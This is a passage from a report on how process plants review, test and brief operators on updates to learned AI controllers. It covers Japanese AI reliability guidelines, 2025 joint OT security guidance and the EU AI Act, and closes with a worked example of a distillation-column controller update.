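People may assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 online participants, who watched a simulated agent collect colored balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and from a small set of ready-made policies, the system then selected the new one that best matched their corrections. The new policy was sometimes worse, as the researchers had warned participants it could be.

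Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board the participant had just corrected, a second on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A fourth group received only a notice that the agent had been updated.

The choice of board mattered most when the new policy was worse on average across 18 test boards. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference in scores recognized this in 72.7% of cases, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. Those who saw the familiar board were better at judging improvements on that board alone (89.8% correct, compared with 77.7%). The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with what they had seen. Operators might therefore give a demonstration good marks on a feedback form after a briefing, even if it had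 hidden the main problem.

Replaying yesterday's shift with the new version of a plant's controller could reassure operators about ordinary running. A simulated upset in which the old and new versions behave very differently would better test whether the update is safe to use.

The experiment did not fairly test whether a notice alone is enough, because the system gave the fourth group every new policy automatically and its members could not reject a bad one. The researchers also note that their participants were not experts in the task and that a grid is simpler than real settings.

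The result applies most directly to the people who approve an update, because they can still reject it. Even with the most revealing board, participants misjudged more than a quarter of the harmful updates, so a demonstration cannot replace testing. A board operator usually has to work with the version that others have approved, so remembering how the versions differ matters more than choosing between them. Participants made their choices right after each demonstration, and neither this experiment nor Amitai and Amir's tested what people remembered weeks later. To find that out for a rare upset, a plant would have to put operators back on the simulator some time after the briefing.

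## Official guidance on AI in plants and the EU AI Act

Two sets of official guidance and one law are relevant to learned controllers in plants. Japanese authorities wrote guidelines specifically for refineries and chemical plants, and security agencies from seven countries published broader advice in December 2025. The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules probably don't apply to most process controllers.

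The most detailed text is the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The council brings together Japan's authorities for industry, firefighting and labor. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarified how AI assessment relates to established hazard studies and added seven practical examples. The agency told local fire authorities about the new edition in its notice *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which has the legal status of advice. No later edition was found. The OECD's policy database entry, *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン*, mentions Japan's general AI Guidelines for Business of March 2026 but does not describe them as a successor.

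### Three layers of quality

The Japanese guidelines divide quality into three layers. Quality in use is what the whole system should achieve for its users, stated in ordinary words. External quality is what the learned component must output to achieve that. Internal quality covers how developers build and maintain the component, under eight headings: four on data, two on the model, and two on software and upkeep. Plants start with quality in use and work down, so users' needs determine how much care developers must take.

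Requirements in the first two layers concern either risk avoidance or performance. Performance requirements allow single mistakes as long as the average over a long period is good. Single mistakes matter for risk avoidance, so a plant that accepted a new version based on its average error alone would have checked only its performance.

The guidelines include operators among the possible users. Their examples for abnormality detection include alerts that come early enough to act on and are not so frequent that checking them takes too much time. The guidelines give no such example for controllers, but their framework allows one. For the distillation column, a plant could require that "a board operator can tell normal control from a fault". The corresponding external quality requirement would have to be testable, such as "the bottoms valve begins to open before the level reaches 60%". An update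 that moved this point to 63% would fail the test, and the plant would know about the change before any operator took over needlessly.

### How human involvement changes the required level

For risk avoidance, engineers give the component an AI safety level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The scale builds on the safety integrity levels (SIL) in international standards, which grade safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. AI safety level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels subdivide the range in which the standards set no special requirement. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes does not allow a learned component to perform a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. If the hazards require such a function, the plant has to redesign the system so that something other than the learned component provides the protection.

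The next table simplifies the council's quick method for choosing a level. "Full assessment" means the plant must either carry out a SIL assessment of all the safety-related systems involved or change the design.

| Worst expected result of a mistake | Component acts directly | Person checks its decision | Component only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
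| Injury needing medical care, or direct damage of at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller direct damage | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, but easy for those at risk to avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bad move by the level controller could cause 5 million yen of damage but no injury. In advisory mode, the required level is 0.1 or 0.2, depending on whether the controller makes a decision for the operator to confirm or only supplies information. If the plant lets the same controller move the valve directly, it must carry out a full assessment, because an operator no longer checks the controller's output before the valve moves.

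In the guidelines, an external safety mechanism is logic that constantly monitors the component's output and corrects or blocks bad values. It can lower the required level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if engineers designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment. For the column, it might reject any valve movement above 5 percentage points a minute. An interlock is separate because it acts on the process whatever the component does. If independent protection of this kind rules out injury and direct damage, the required level can fall to 0. This is an official version of the argument from hard limits, and it still applies after a model update if the same conditions are met.

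The AI safety level then determines how much development work is needed. Level 0.1 requires the first of three grades of internal quality, level 0.2 the second and level 1 the third. Performance levels also set a required grade, and the stricter of the two grades applies. For example, a controller with a low safety level but a contractual target for energy savings would need the second grade.

The reduction for human checking is the weakest part of the method. The table's columns depend on who makes the final decision and don't account for how often that person would catch a bad proposal. Bainbridge argued that operators often can't judge a computer's decisions in detail, and some participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant followed only the AI adviser. A plant that claims the reduction should first give its operators some bad proposals on a simulator and count how many they reject.

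### The guidelines' example of an optimizing controller

One of the five use cases in the guidelines, "optimization of operation", is close to learned controllers. In it, a reinforcement-learning component takes in data on equipment, weather and production and presents operating settings, which an operator accepts or rejects. The use case covers steady operation as well as unsteady periods such as startup, shutdown and product changes. In an example from Chiyoda Corporation, a refinery switches crude oils roughly every three days, and an experienced operator spends about half a day adjusting more than ten settings each time.

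For risk avoidance, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes suggests that the system should never cause operating conditions that exceed the equipment's safe limits. The component must accordingly keep its settings within the corresponding range. For performance, the council suggests aiming to raise production in steady operation by a given percentage or to cut the time needed to reach steady operation by a given percentage. Because the example assumes an external safety mechanism and an independent shutdown system, the component needs a level of only 0 to 0.2. The council warns that this level depends on the example's assumptions and may not apply to a real plant.

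The use case assumes advisory mode. The guidelines predate the Yokkaichi controller's 35-day test of direct control, so they describe it as a system whose suggestions people could accept or reject. A plant that applied the example's low level to a controller that moves valves by itself would be using the wrong column of the table.

The advice on testing applies in either mode. Developers need a simulator because a real plant can't supply enough data on conditions such as operation near the upper limits of its equipment, and they must verify the simulator fully. They should include disturbances such as weather, and avoid choosing a biased set of cases when the component learns from experienced operators. The council requires a test before operation starts, and rejects the option of putting an untested reinforcement-learning system into service in a plant and letting it improve as it runs.

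Once the component is running, staff should regularly check its suggested optimum and confirm that raw materials stay within the range it learned from. The council also warns that pushing operation to the limit to reach the target can make the process less stable, and suggests restricting the component's output. Operators could use all of this in a briefing. For example, they can understand the warning "The controller has not learned from this type of crude" without an explanation of the policy.

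### Correlations without a known cause

The council's use case on early signs of abnormality covers a component that watches many sensors and warns of trouble 20 minutes to a few days before it would become apparent. The council does not rule out relying on correlation alone for these warnings, provided that the user and the vendor have an agreement that ensures safety. Some people in the industry argue that a plant should not use such a warning unless engineers can identify the cause and explain how it leads to the abnormality. The council answers that much of the value of machine learning lies in finding correlations whose causes nobody knows.

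This is reasonable for a warning. A person investigates before anyone changes the process, so a false alarm mainly wastes time, although a missed abnormality could do much more harm. The use case also requires the component to report the location and severity of the suspected abnormality and the variables that correlate with it. If the warning correlates with rising pressure in one pipe, the operator knows where to look, even if nobody can explain the correlation.

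The same position is harder to extend to a controller, because a controller that relies on a false correlation acts on it. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, chose a setpoint that was right only as long as a sensor read too high. Besides accuracy, the agreement would need to cover which limits hold when the correlation fails, what protects the plant then, and who has to be told before a technician recalibrates a sensor. The agreement is between the user company and the vendor, so a board operator might never see its terms unless the plant writes them into a procedure.

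### Skills, drift and failsafes

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, covers a wider range of sites, including power and water systems. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Most of the agencies work on cyber security. The guidance is voluntary, and much of it concerns data protection, network access and suppliers. Most of its examples are systems that predict failures or detect anomalies, so controllers that move valves get less attention than their risks justify.

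The agencies share Bainbridge's concern that operators will lose manual skills. They add that staff may misread an AI system's output or miss something important because the system missed it too. They advise teaching operators the basics of AI, what to do if its output is wrong, and how to check that output by other means, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors or their own senses. For the column, an operator who doubts the level reading behind a valve movement could compare the flows in and out, or send someone to look at a local gauge. Training in such checks remains valid after a model update because it depends on the equipment, not the policy. The agencies don't say how often operators should practice manual control.

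The guidance also suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, but later calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. A plant's safety should therefore not depend on getting such explanations.

CISA and its partners use "model drift" to mean a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, for instance after a change in the production process. This happened at the Mandan refinery. The controller itself stays the same, so operators don't see a new version number that would alert them. The agencies recommend logging the system's inputs and outputs and setting safe bounds to reveal drift. On the column, an alarm on the daily average valve position might show that the controller was working harder to hold the same level.

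Under the guidance, plants should also know in which conditions the AI gives unreliable results, and the ratio of false alarms to real ones. Suppose a fault detector runs for 10,000 hours, of which ten contain a real fault. If it catches nine of the ten and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other hours, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only one alarm in twelve is real. An operator told only that the detector is "99% accurate" would be badly prepared for so many false alarms.

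Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, with simple tests that staff can repeat quickly. More realistic tests follow, including some with real control hardware connected to a simulated process. The system should move to the live plant for further testing only after these steps. The agencies note that virtual controllers can speed up the work when physical effects do not need modeling. Virtual controllers would help to check whether a new version communicates properly with the DCS, but not how the column responds to it.

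The agencies want people to remain responsible for functional safety, and they advise plants to limit direct control by AI without a person involved. They warn that problems with such systems can grow before operators notice. For AI that keeps changing the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or other points at which a person has to intervene. The guidance does not address continuous adaptation more directly than this, and it leaves the choice of thresholds to the plant.

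Every AI-enabled process should also have a way back to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should decide in advance the performance level at which they will switch back. They should also add the AI's new ways of failing to their existing safety and emergency procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. The guidance recommends contracts that give the operator control over disabling AI features. It also calls for vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This disclosure matters for behavior that was unknown at the time of the briefing. If a vendor reports an odd response found at another customer's site, the plant can warn its own operators, provided that someone in purchasing or engineering passes the message to the control room.

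### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a plant controller can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first route covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on this list, so the column's controller would not qualify merely because the plant is hazardous. The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. At a waterworks, a learned system that detects dangerous pressure would therefore probably qualify, but a learned controller that adjusts pumps to save energy probably would not.

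The second route covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under certain EU product laws, including those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. It applies only if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. A boiler sold with a learned system for preventing excess pressure could meet both conditions. A level controller that a plant adds to an existing column is less likely to meet them, because it may not be part of any such product. Calling the controller an optimizer does not by itself exclude it, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property.

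An amendment to the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as water and electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment made other changes too, so companies also need to check the amended wording of the categories.

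Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterward. A controller installed in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, until an update changed its design significantly. The preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Refitting the same network on another month of data might not qualify, but extending the controller from steady operation to startups probably would.

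### What the Act requires for operators

The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, usually the supplier, and the deployer, here the plant. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create a risk. They must also describe human oversight arrangements and any maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

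Among other things, the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation.

The plant must use the system according to the instructions, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Authority would have mattered at Yokkaichi, where operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller. Before using a high-risk system at a workplace, an employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it, but this notice need not include training in how to run a column with the system.

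The 2024 text also required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making this a task for governments instead, so a plant should not rely on the original wording. Either way, an operator with general knowledge of AI would still not know how a new version of a controller differs from the previous one.

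### Duties at each update

The three texts treat a new version of a controller differently.

| | Japanese guidelines | 2025 joint guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice | Voluntary | Binding |
| Review at every update | Yes, including by field staff | Validation before deployment, but no set review | New assessment only after a substantial modification |
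| Operator briefing at every update | Not specified | Not specified | Not expressly required |
| Accepted in place of a full description | Output limits, independent protection and recorded tests | Safe bounds, logs and a fallback | Stated capabilities, limitations and known risks |

The Japanese guidelines have the clearest procedure for updating a learned component. The plant should decide beforehand how often to update the component, or what will trigger an update, and how it will test a candidate and decide whether to install it. A change to equipment or operating procedures also calls for an update. The developers then revise the component, the control-system staff revise the logic around it, and the field staff review the update as its users. The guidelines count board operators as field staff, along with managers and maintenance engineers. Reviewers rely on their own expertise and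 do not need to have read the guidelines.

This gives operators a say that the federal PSSR rule does not guarantee them. Safety staff review the protective systems during design and the test results before acceptance, but the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes does not list them among the participants in the update step. If an update comes with a wider operating envelope, the plant should involve safety staff again. The council also excludes operating procedures and manuals from the scope of its guidance. It states that plants must carry out change management when introducing the component alters equipment, systems or procedures, but leaves the method to them.

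CISA and its partners encourage plants to keep refining their models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment, but this advice doesn't include telling operators about each new version. They also suggest putting an AI system's recommendations, such as replacing a generator part early, through the plant's existing change process, but this suggestion doesn't cover changes to the system itself. A plant could therefore follow the advice on frequent refinement and still have operators whose expectations are based on a model several versions old.

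Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that goes on learning in service, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, but the instructions for use must describe them. This allows frequent updates but makes the quality of the original description very important. A statement that the parameters may change monthly is of little use to an operator unless it also gives a limit that holds for every version, such as that the valve will never move by more than 5 points a minute.

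The Act does not explicitly require that workers receive notice of each update. Its requirement for competent overseers could plausibly be read to imply this, because an operator who knows only the old version may no longer be competent to oversee the new one.

A US plant that adopted the Japanese review would still have to inform and train every affected operator under OSHA's rule. The operator who took part in the review would know what had changed, but operators on other shifts would need a briefing.

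## A worked example of one update taken through review and briefing

The plant and numbers in this example are imaginary. The plant has a distillation column like the one used so far in this report. A learned controller holds the liquid level by moving the bottoms valve once a minute, with a setpoint of 50% and limits of 30% and 70%. An interlock with its own level transmitter stops the feed at 70%, and the fallback is a PID loop. Twelve board operators run the column on four shifts of three. On April 1, the supplier delivers version 2 of the controller to replace version 1.

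### Comparing the two versions

The engineers replay plant records from January 1 to March 31 through both versions. They cannot use older records, because in December the plant replaced a flow meter that both versions read. Ninety days at one-minute steps give 129,600 comparisons. The two valve commands differ by more than 5% of the valve's travel in 2,592 of them, or 2%.

That average would mislead operators, because most of the differences occurred in cold weather at low feed. Of the 2,592 minutes in which the versions disagreed, 2,100 were when it was colder than 5 °C outside and the feed was between 50% and 65% of normal. The column spent only 6,000 minutes in those conditions, so the versions disagreed 35% of the time there and about 0.4% of the time elsewhere. An operator may never notice the update on a mild day but will see the difference within minutes on a cold night at low feed.

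Replay cannot show what the column would have done next, so the engineers use the simulator. In cold weather at low feed, version 2 keeps the bottoms valve shut until the level reaches 63%, while version 1 opens it at 60%. The level peaks at 65% and then falls. Nobody can explain why version 2 opens the valve later, and the engineers find no pattern in the other 492 minutes.

The plant keeps version 2 because the level stays well inside its limits, and it plans to tell operators about the delay. The plant could ask the supplier to remove the difference, but the correction might cause other failures. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners fixed one problem and saw the model start failing in unrelated ways. A corrected version would also need a full set of new tests.

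The engineers then simulate 500 upsets, 100 each of feed surges, feed losses, steam losses, sudden rain and late responses from the bottoms valve. No run breaches a limit. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6% for upsets like those sampled, but about 3% for any single kind, which has only 100 runs. In 11 runs, the level rises above 66% before recovering.

They leave a stuck level transmitter out of the 500 because no controller can reliably hold a level it cannot measure. When the transmitter sticks, the outcome depends on the operator and the interlock, so they include this fault in the operators' exercise.

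### Seven questions for the review

Version 2 does not change the process safety information, so the law may not require a PSSR. The plant carries out a short one for every model update anyway. AIChE accepts less rigorous readiness reviews for lower-risk processes and suggests very flexible practices where operations change often.

Published checklists need adapting because most of their questions are about hardware. AIChE's *PSSR Checklist Example A-1* has 99 items, from pressure tests to pest control. AIChE publishes three other forms with it, and the one for design reviews has only two questions on computer software. The plant takes six questions from these forms and adds one of its own.

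| Question | What the reviewers need to see | Related item in AIChE's forms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the installed version the one that engineers tested? | Matching checksums for the controller file and the file of limits | Software records, archiving and protection |
| Do the limits hold whatever the network commands? | Test commands outside the operating envelope, all blocked by the DCS | Safeguards that keep the process within its safe operating envelope |
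| Does the interlock work? | The latest full test, through to the feed valve, and no active bypass | Interlock testing through to the final element |
| Does the fallback take over? | One switch to the PID loop by hand and one after a loss of communication | Fail-safe condition of controllers |
| Do the procedures fit version 2? | An operator carrying out the revised steps on the screen | Up-to-date, approved procedures |
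| Has everyone who will run version 2 passed the exercise? | Names and dates | Job training and training records |
| Has the plant agreed when to withdraw version 2? | Written conditions and a named person on each shift who can act on them | None |

A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The person who compares the checksums should not be the one who loaded the file. The US Department of Energy (DOE) standard *Conduct of Operations* (2026) similarly requires independent verification for critical equipment at DOE nuclear facilities, in which a separate qualified person checks that a component is in its proper state.

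The interlock is harder to check because a full test closes the feed valve and stops production. Version 2 doesn't alter the interlock, so the reviewers accept the test from the last shutdown, as long as the next one isn't overdue. They still look for bypasses, since someone could have put one in place at any time.

The reviewers also need a rule for handling "no" answers, because Bayer started up despite one. A short form from the University of Notre Dame requires a corrective action for every "no" and has the team mark which actions must be complete before anyone uses the equipment. The plant adopts this rule and puts a board operator on the team.

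Under the withdrawal conditions, version 2 comes out of service if the interlock stops the feed while version 2 is in control, if operators have to switch it off three times in a month, or if engineers find a situation where it performs clearly worse than version 1. The column then runs on the PID loop, because going back to version 1 would be another update.

### The difference briefing

A process engineer gives the briefing in person and hands out one page:

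1. What has not changed: the screens, the alarms, the 50% setpoint, the 30% and 70% limits, the PID loop and the interlock.
2. Where the versions are known to differ: below 5 °C outside, with the feed between 50% and 65% of normal, version 2 opens the bottoms valve at a level of 63%. Version 1 opened it at 60%. On the simulator, the level peaked at 65% and came back down. Nobody knows why version 2 waits. The versions also differed for about eight hours last winter at times that fit no pattern.
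3. What nobody has tested: startups, feed below half the normal rate, and weather hotter than 25 °C. Use the PID loop in all three.
4. What the controller may never do: move the valve by more than 5 percentage points in a minute, or open it beyond 90%. If either happens, the DCS limits have failed. Take manual control and call the shift supervisor.
5. When to switch it off without asking anyone: the level is at 66% or above and still rising, or at 34% or below and still falling; the two level readings differ by more than 5 points; or the valve has stood at 90% for ten minutes and the level is not falling.
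6. How to run the column afterwards: if the two level readings agree, switch to the PID loop. If they differ, set the valve by hand, because the PID loop uses the same transmitter as the controller. Make the bottoms flow equal to the feed minus the distillate, and ask the outside operator to read the gauge on the column. Leave version 2 off until an engineer has found the cause.

The engineers can lift the restriction on hot weather once they have compared the versions on warm-weather records.

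Cabrera and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to tell people where a system is weak. They had 225 online participants identify fake reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI described as 90% accurate. Others had the AI's help and also saw a note on 10 of the 30 cases, giving the AI's accuracy for that type of case. The notes could raise accuracy, partly because people corrected the AI where it was weak. People also relied on the AI more in the cases that had no note.

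This extra reliance was useful in the experiment because the AI was better in the other cases. In a plant, if the briefing doesn't mention low feed, operators could assume that version 2 handles it well, which is why the briefing needs its third part. The benefit also depended on whether people could correct the AI once they knew it was wrong, which for operators means being able to run the column without it.

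Participants saw each note beside the case it applied to, but an operator briefed in April may not see a cold night at low feed until November. The plant therefore programs the DCS to display "Version 2: valve opens at 63%" whenever those conditions occur. The participants weren't operators, and nobody updated the AI during the experiment, so the experiment supports the general idea of using notes more than the details of this briefing.

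### Four runs on the simulator

Each operator then works alone through four simulator runs in random order. Each run starts on a cold night with the feed at 60% of normal. In two runs, version 2 behaves as it should. In another, the instructor takes the controller's place and holds the valve shut, as if the controller had failed. In the remaining run, the level transmitter sticks at 58% while the real level climbs by one percentage point a minute. The simulator sounds every alarm that would sound in the plant.

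To pass, an operator has to leave version 2 on in both normal runs and switch it off in both faulty ones before the real level reaches 70%. The operator must also choose the right way to run the column afterwards and get the level falling within five minutes. Someone who always switches version 2 off would fail the normal runs, and someone who decides by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four decisions right.

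If an operator fails, they practice and try again with different runs. If three or more of the 12 operators fail, the plant assumes the briefing or the screen is at fault and revises it. Even if all 12 pass at the first attempt, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%, so the hazard review should not treat the operator as the last protection against a high level. The plant repeats two of the runs in October, before the cold weather returns.

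### Cover for absent shifts

With four shifts, some operators are always away when an update arrives. Under the method in DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Operations and Administration Updates Through Required Reading* (1992), managers mark some documents for immediate reading, and staff must read them before taking over a post that the documents affect. Each employee initials and dates a sheet. DOE replaced the guide with a 2019 handbook, but the method is still easy to copy.

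Initials show only that someone has read a page, so the plant's sheet has separate entries for the briefing and for passing the exercise. An operator who comes back from leave and is missing either entry does not run the column with version 2. A colleague on the same shift takes the board, or the column runs on the PID loop until the operator has passed.

The other safeguard is the shift handover. Under DOE (1993) guidance, incoming staff review specified documents, look over the control panels and discuss the state of the facility with the outgoing shift before taking responsibility. The plant updates its handover checklist to include the controller's version number and any recent switch to the fallback.

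### An advisory period with a stopping rule

After the review, version 1 stays in control while version 2 runs beside it. When their commands differ by more than 5 points, the screen shows both, and the operator can accept version 2's. Version 2 then controls the valve until the two commands agree again. At last winter's rate, they would differ for about 29 minutes a day on average, so accepting commands would be less work than typing in every setting. The review and the exercise have to come before this stage because accepting a command puts version 2 in control.

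The plant writes the stopping rule before the trial begins so that managers can't stop after a good week or keep extending a poor trial until it looks better. The trial ends at once if the interlock stops the feed or a DCS limit fails while version 2 is controlling the valve. Version 2 takes over fully after at least 14 days if operators have accepted it in 30 separate episodes, ten of them in cold weather at low feed, and the level has never passed 66%. The trial ends after 42 days regardless of how many episodes have been counted.

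Because the trial starts in spring, it may end with fewer than ten cold episodes. In that case, version 2 takes over only in the conditions that operators have seen, and the PID loop runs the column on cold nights at low feed until the plant can repeat the trial next winter. If there haven't been enough episodes in the other conditions either, version 1 stays in use.

Thirty clean episodes would still leave an upper bound of about 10%, so the trial adds little statistical evidence of safety. It mainly lets operators watch version 2 on the real column while they can still refuse its proposals. The plant records every refusal and the reason, because a run of refusals from one shift may point to something the engineers missed.

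Version 2 takes over weeks after the review, and by then someone may have changed a procedure or joined a shift. *Management of Change & Pre-Startup Safety Review* (Welsh, Ho and Turner, 2023), a presentation by three Air Liquide employees, includes among common problems that procedures and training are confirmed only once. It also describes a final "ready to operate" review after commissioning. On the morning of the switch, plant staff check the checksums, the procedures and the names again.

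### If updates come every month

The briefing and exercise take about 100 minutes for each operator, or 20 hours for all 12. Monthly updates would take 240 hours a year. A more serious problem is that operators may stop listening.

People can miss important news when it arrives among less important items, as happened to two airline pilots in July 2017. Air Canada flight 759 was approaching San Francisco at night while one of two parallel runways was closed. The pilots expected to see two runways and lined up with a taxiway on which four planes were waiting. They broke off the landing, but the plane came within 60 feet of the ground. Neither pilot could recall reading about the closure, which was on page 8 of a 27-page package, marked with bold type and a red "NEW". They had also received the news in a cockpit message of 14 unbroken lines in capital letters.

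The NTSB concluded that the presentation did not convey how important the closure was, and noted that people remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle. Both pilots were also tired, and the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, so the incident does not show how much the presentation alone contributed. The plant's engineer still has good reason to open and close the talk with the switch-off rule and leave it on a card at the console.

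Repeating earlier information can also hide what has changed. According to FlightGlobal, an inquiry into a November 2018 runway overrun found that ten of 22 runway notices repeated earlier information with modifications, which readers could identify only by comparing each notice with its previous version. If the plant reissued the whole page every month with one number altered, operators would have to compare it with the previous month's page to find the change.

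The plant therefore holds the full briefing and exercise only for updates that change a limit, the fallback or the switch-off rule, or that add a situation in which operators would see the controller behave differently. For other updates, the shift supervisor takes two minutes at handover to give the version number and confirm that operators don't need to do anything differently. This still informs every operator, as the law requires, and leaves time for questions. DOE's 1992 guide likewise advises managers to assign people only the documents that pertain to them.

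But small changes can add up. If the valve opens one percentage point later each month, at 61%, then 62%, then 63%, no single update may seem worth a full briefing. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the last one operators practiced on, as well as with the version it replaces.

The most effective remedy is to update less often. Quarterly updates would cut the 240 hours to 80 and give operators time to get used to each version. Monthly updates are justified only if the supplier can show that waiting two more months would cause the plant a substantial loss.

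### False confidence from selected examples

The engineer will want to show operators a few recordings of version 2, and the choice of recordings could make version 2 look better than it is. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) offers some evidence of this danger. Participants gave the same answer as an AI model 57% of the time without its help and 72% of the time with it, and they also became less uncertain. Much of the added agreement was justified, since their accuracy rose too. But some people followed the model when it was plainly wrong, mostly in the two groups that saw examples as explanations.

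The comparison is loose, because those examples explained single answers, whereas the plant's recordings would show how a new version behaves. The plant takes three precautions. It includes a recording of the worst of the 500 upsets, in which the level reached 68%. The engineer tells operators how many runs there were and why they are seeing these recordings. The simulator exercise includes faults that appear in none of the recordings, so even a confident operator is likely to fail it if they have learned only from them.

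### Warnings too general to act on

A warning such as "Version 2 may behave differently, so monitor it closely" is true of every update and gives operators nothing to act on. Such warnings mainly protect the people who write them. Aviation Week's *Cause & Circumstance* reports that OpsGroup, an organization that shares flight information, has similarly complained that states issuing notices to pilots put legal self-defense ahead of usability.

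Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of an AI's behavior be actionable, simple and limited to what is common or serious. To apply this, the plant asks a board operator what he or she would do differently after reading each line of the briefing. If the answer is "nothing", the engineers rewrite the line or remove it. For example, they replace "Not tested at low feed" with "Below half the normal feed, use the PID loop".

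The briefing keeps one general statement about the eight hours of scattered differences that the engineers cannot explain, because without it operators might think the list of differences was complete. The statement alone doesn't support a specific instruction, but the switch-off rule still applies because it depends on the level and the valve, regardless of the cause of the controller's behavior. Unforeseen behavior would trigger the rule if it drove the level past 66%, but not if it spoiled the product while the level stayed normal, so operators also need the usual limits on temperature and composition.

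### Evidence and judgment behind each step

None of the studies or accidents behind this design tested the whole sequence on board operators.

| Step | Supporting evidence | What the plant had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checking version, limits, interlock and fallback | Bayer's review missed a disabled interlock and a missing valve | When an older interlock test is good enough |
| Describing known differences | Cabrera and colleagues found that notes on weak spots could help | That a 5% difference in valve travel matters |
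| Listing what nobody tested | Participants relied more on the AI where they saw no note | Using the PID loop in those conditions |
| Switching off at 66% and rising | The level passed 66% in only 11 of 500 simulated upsets | That up to 11 needless takeovers are an acceptable price |
| Mixing normal and faulty runs | Boeing's simulator test left out the alerts of a real failure | Four runs, with no mistakes allowed |
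| Advisory period | Operators at Yokkaichi met surprises even after six months | 14 to 42 days and 30 episodes |
| Full briefings only for important changes | The NTSB found that relevant items get lost among others | Which changes count as important |

The plant can replace some of these judgments with evidence from its own records. For every takeover, the shift supervisor notes the level, the trigger and whether an engineer later found a fault. If operators switch version 2 off ten times in a year and engineers find a fault only once, the 66% line may be too cautious. If the interlock stops the feed before an operator has acted, the line is too high or the operators had too little time. In either case, the plant would have to change the rule, and that change would require a full briefing.
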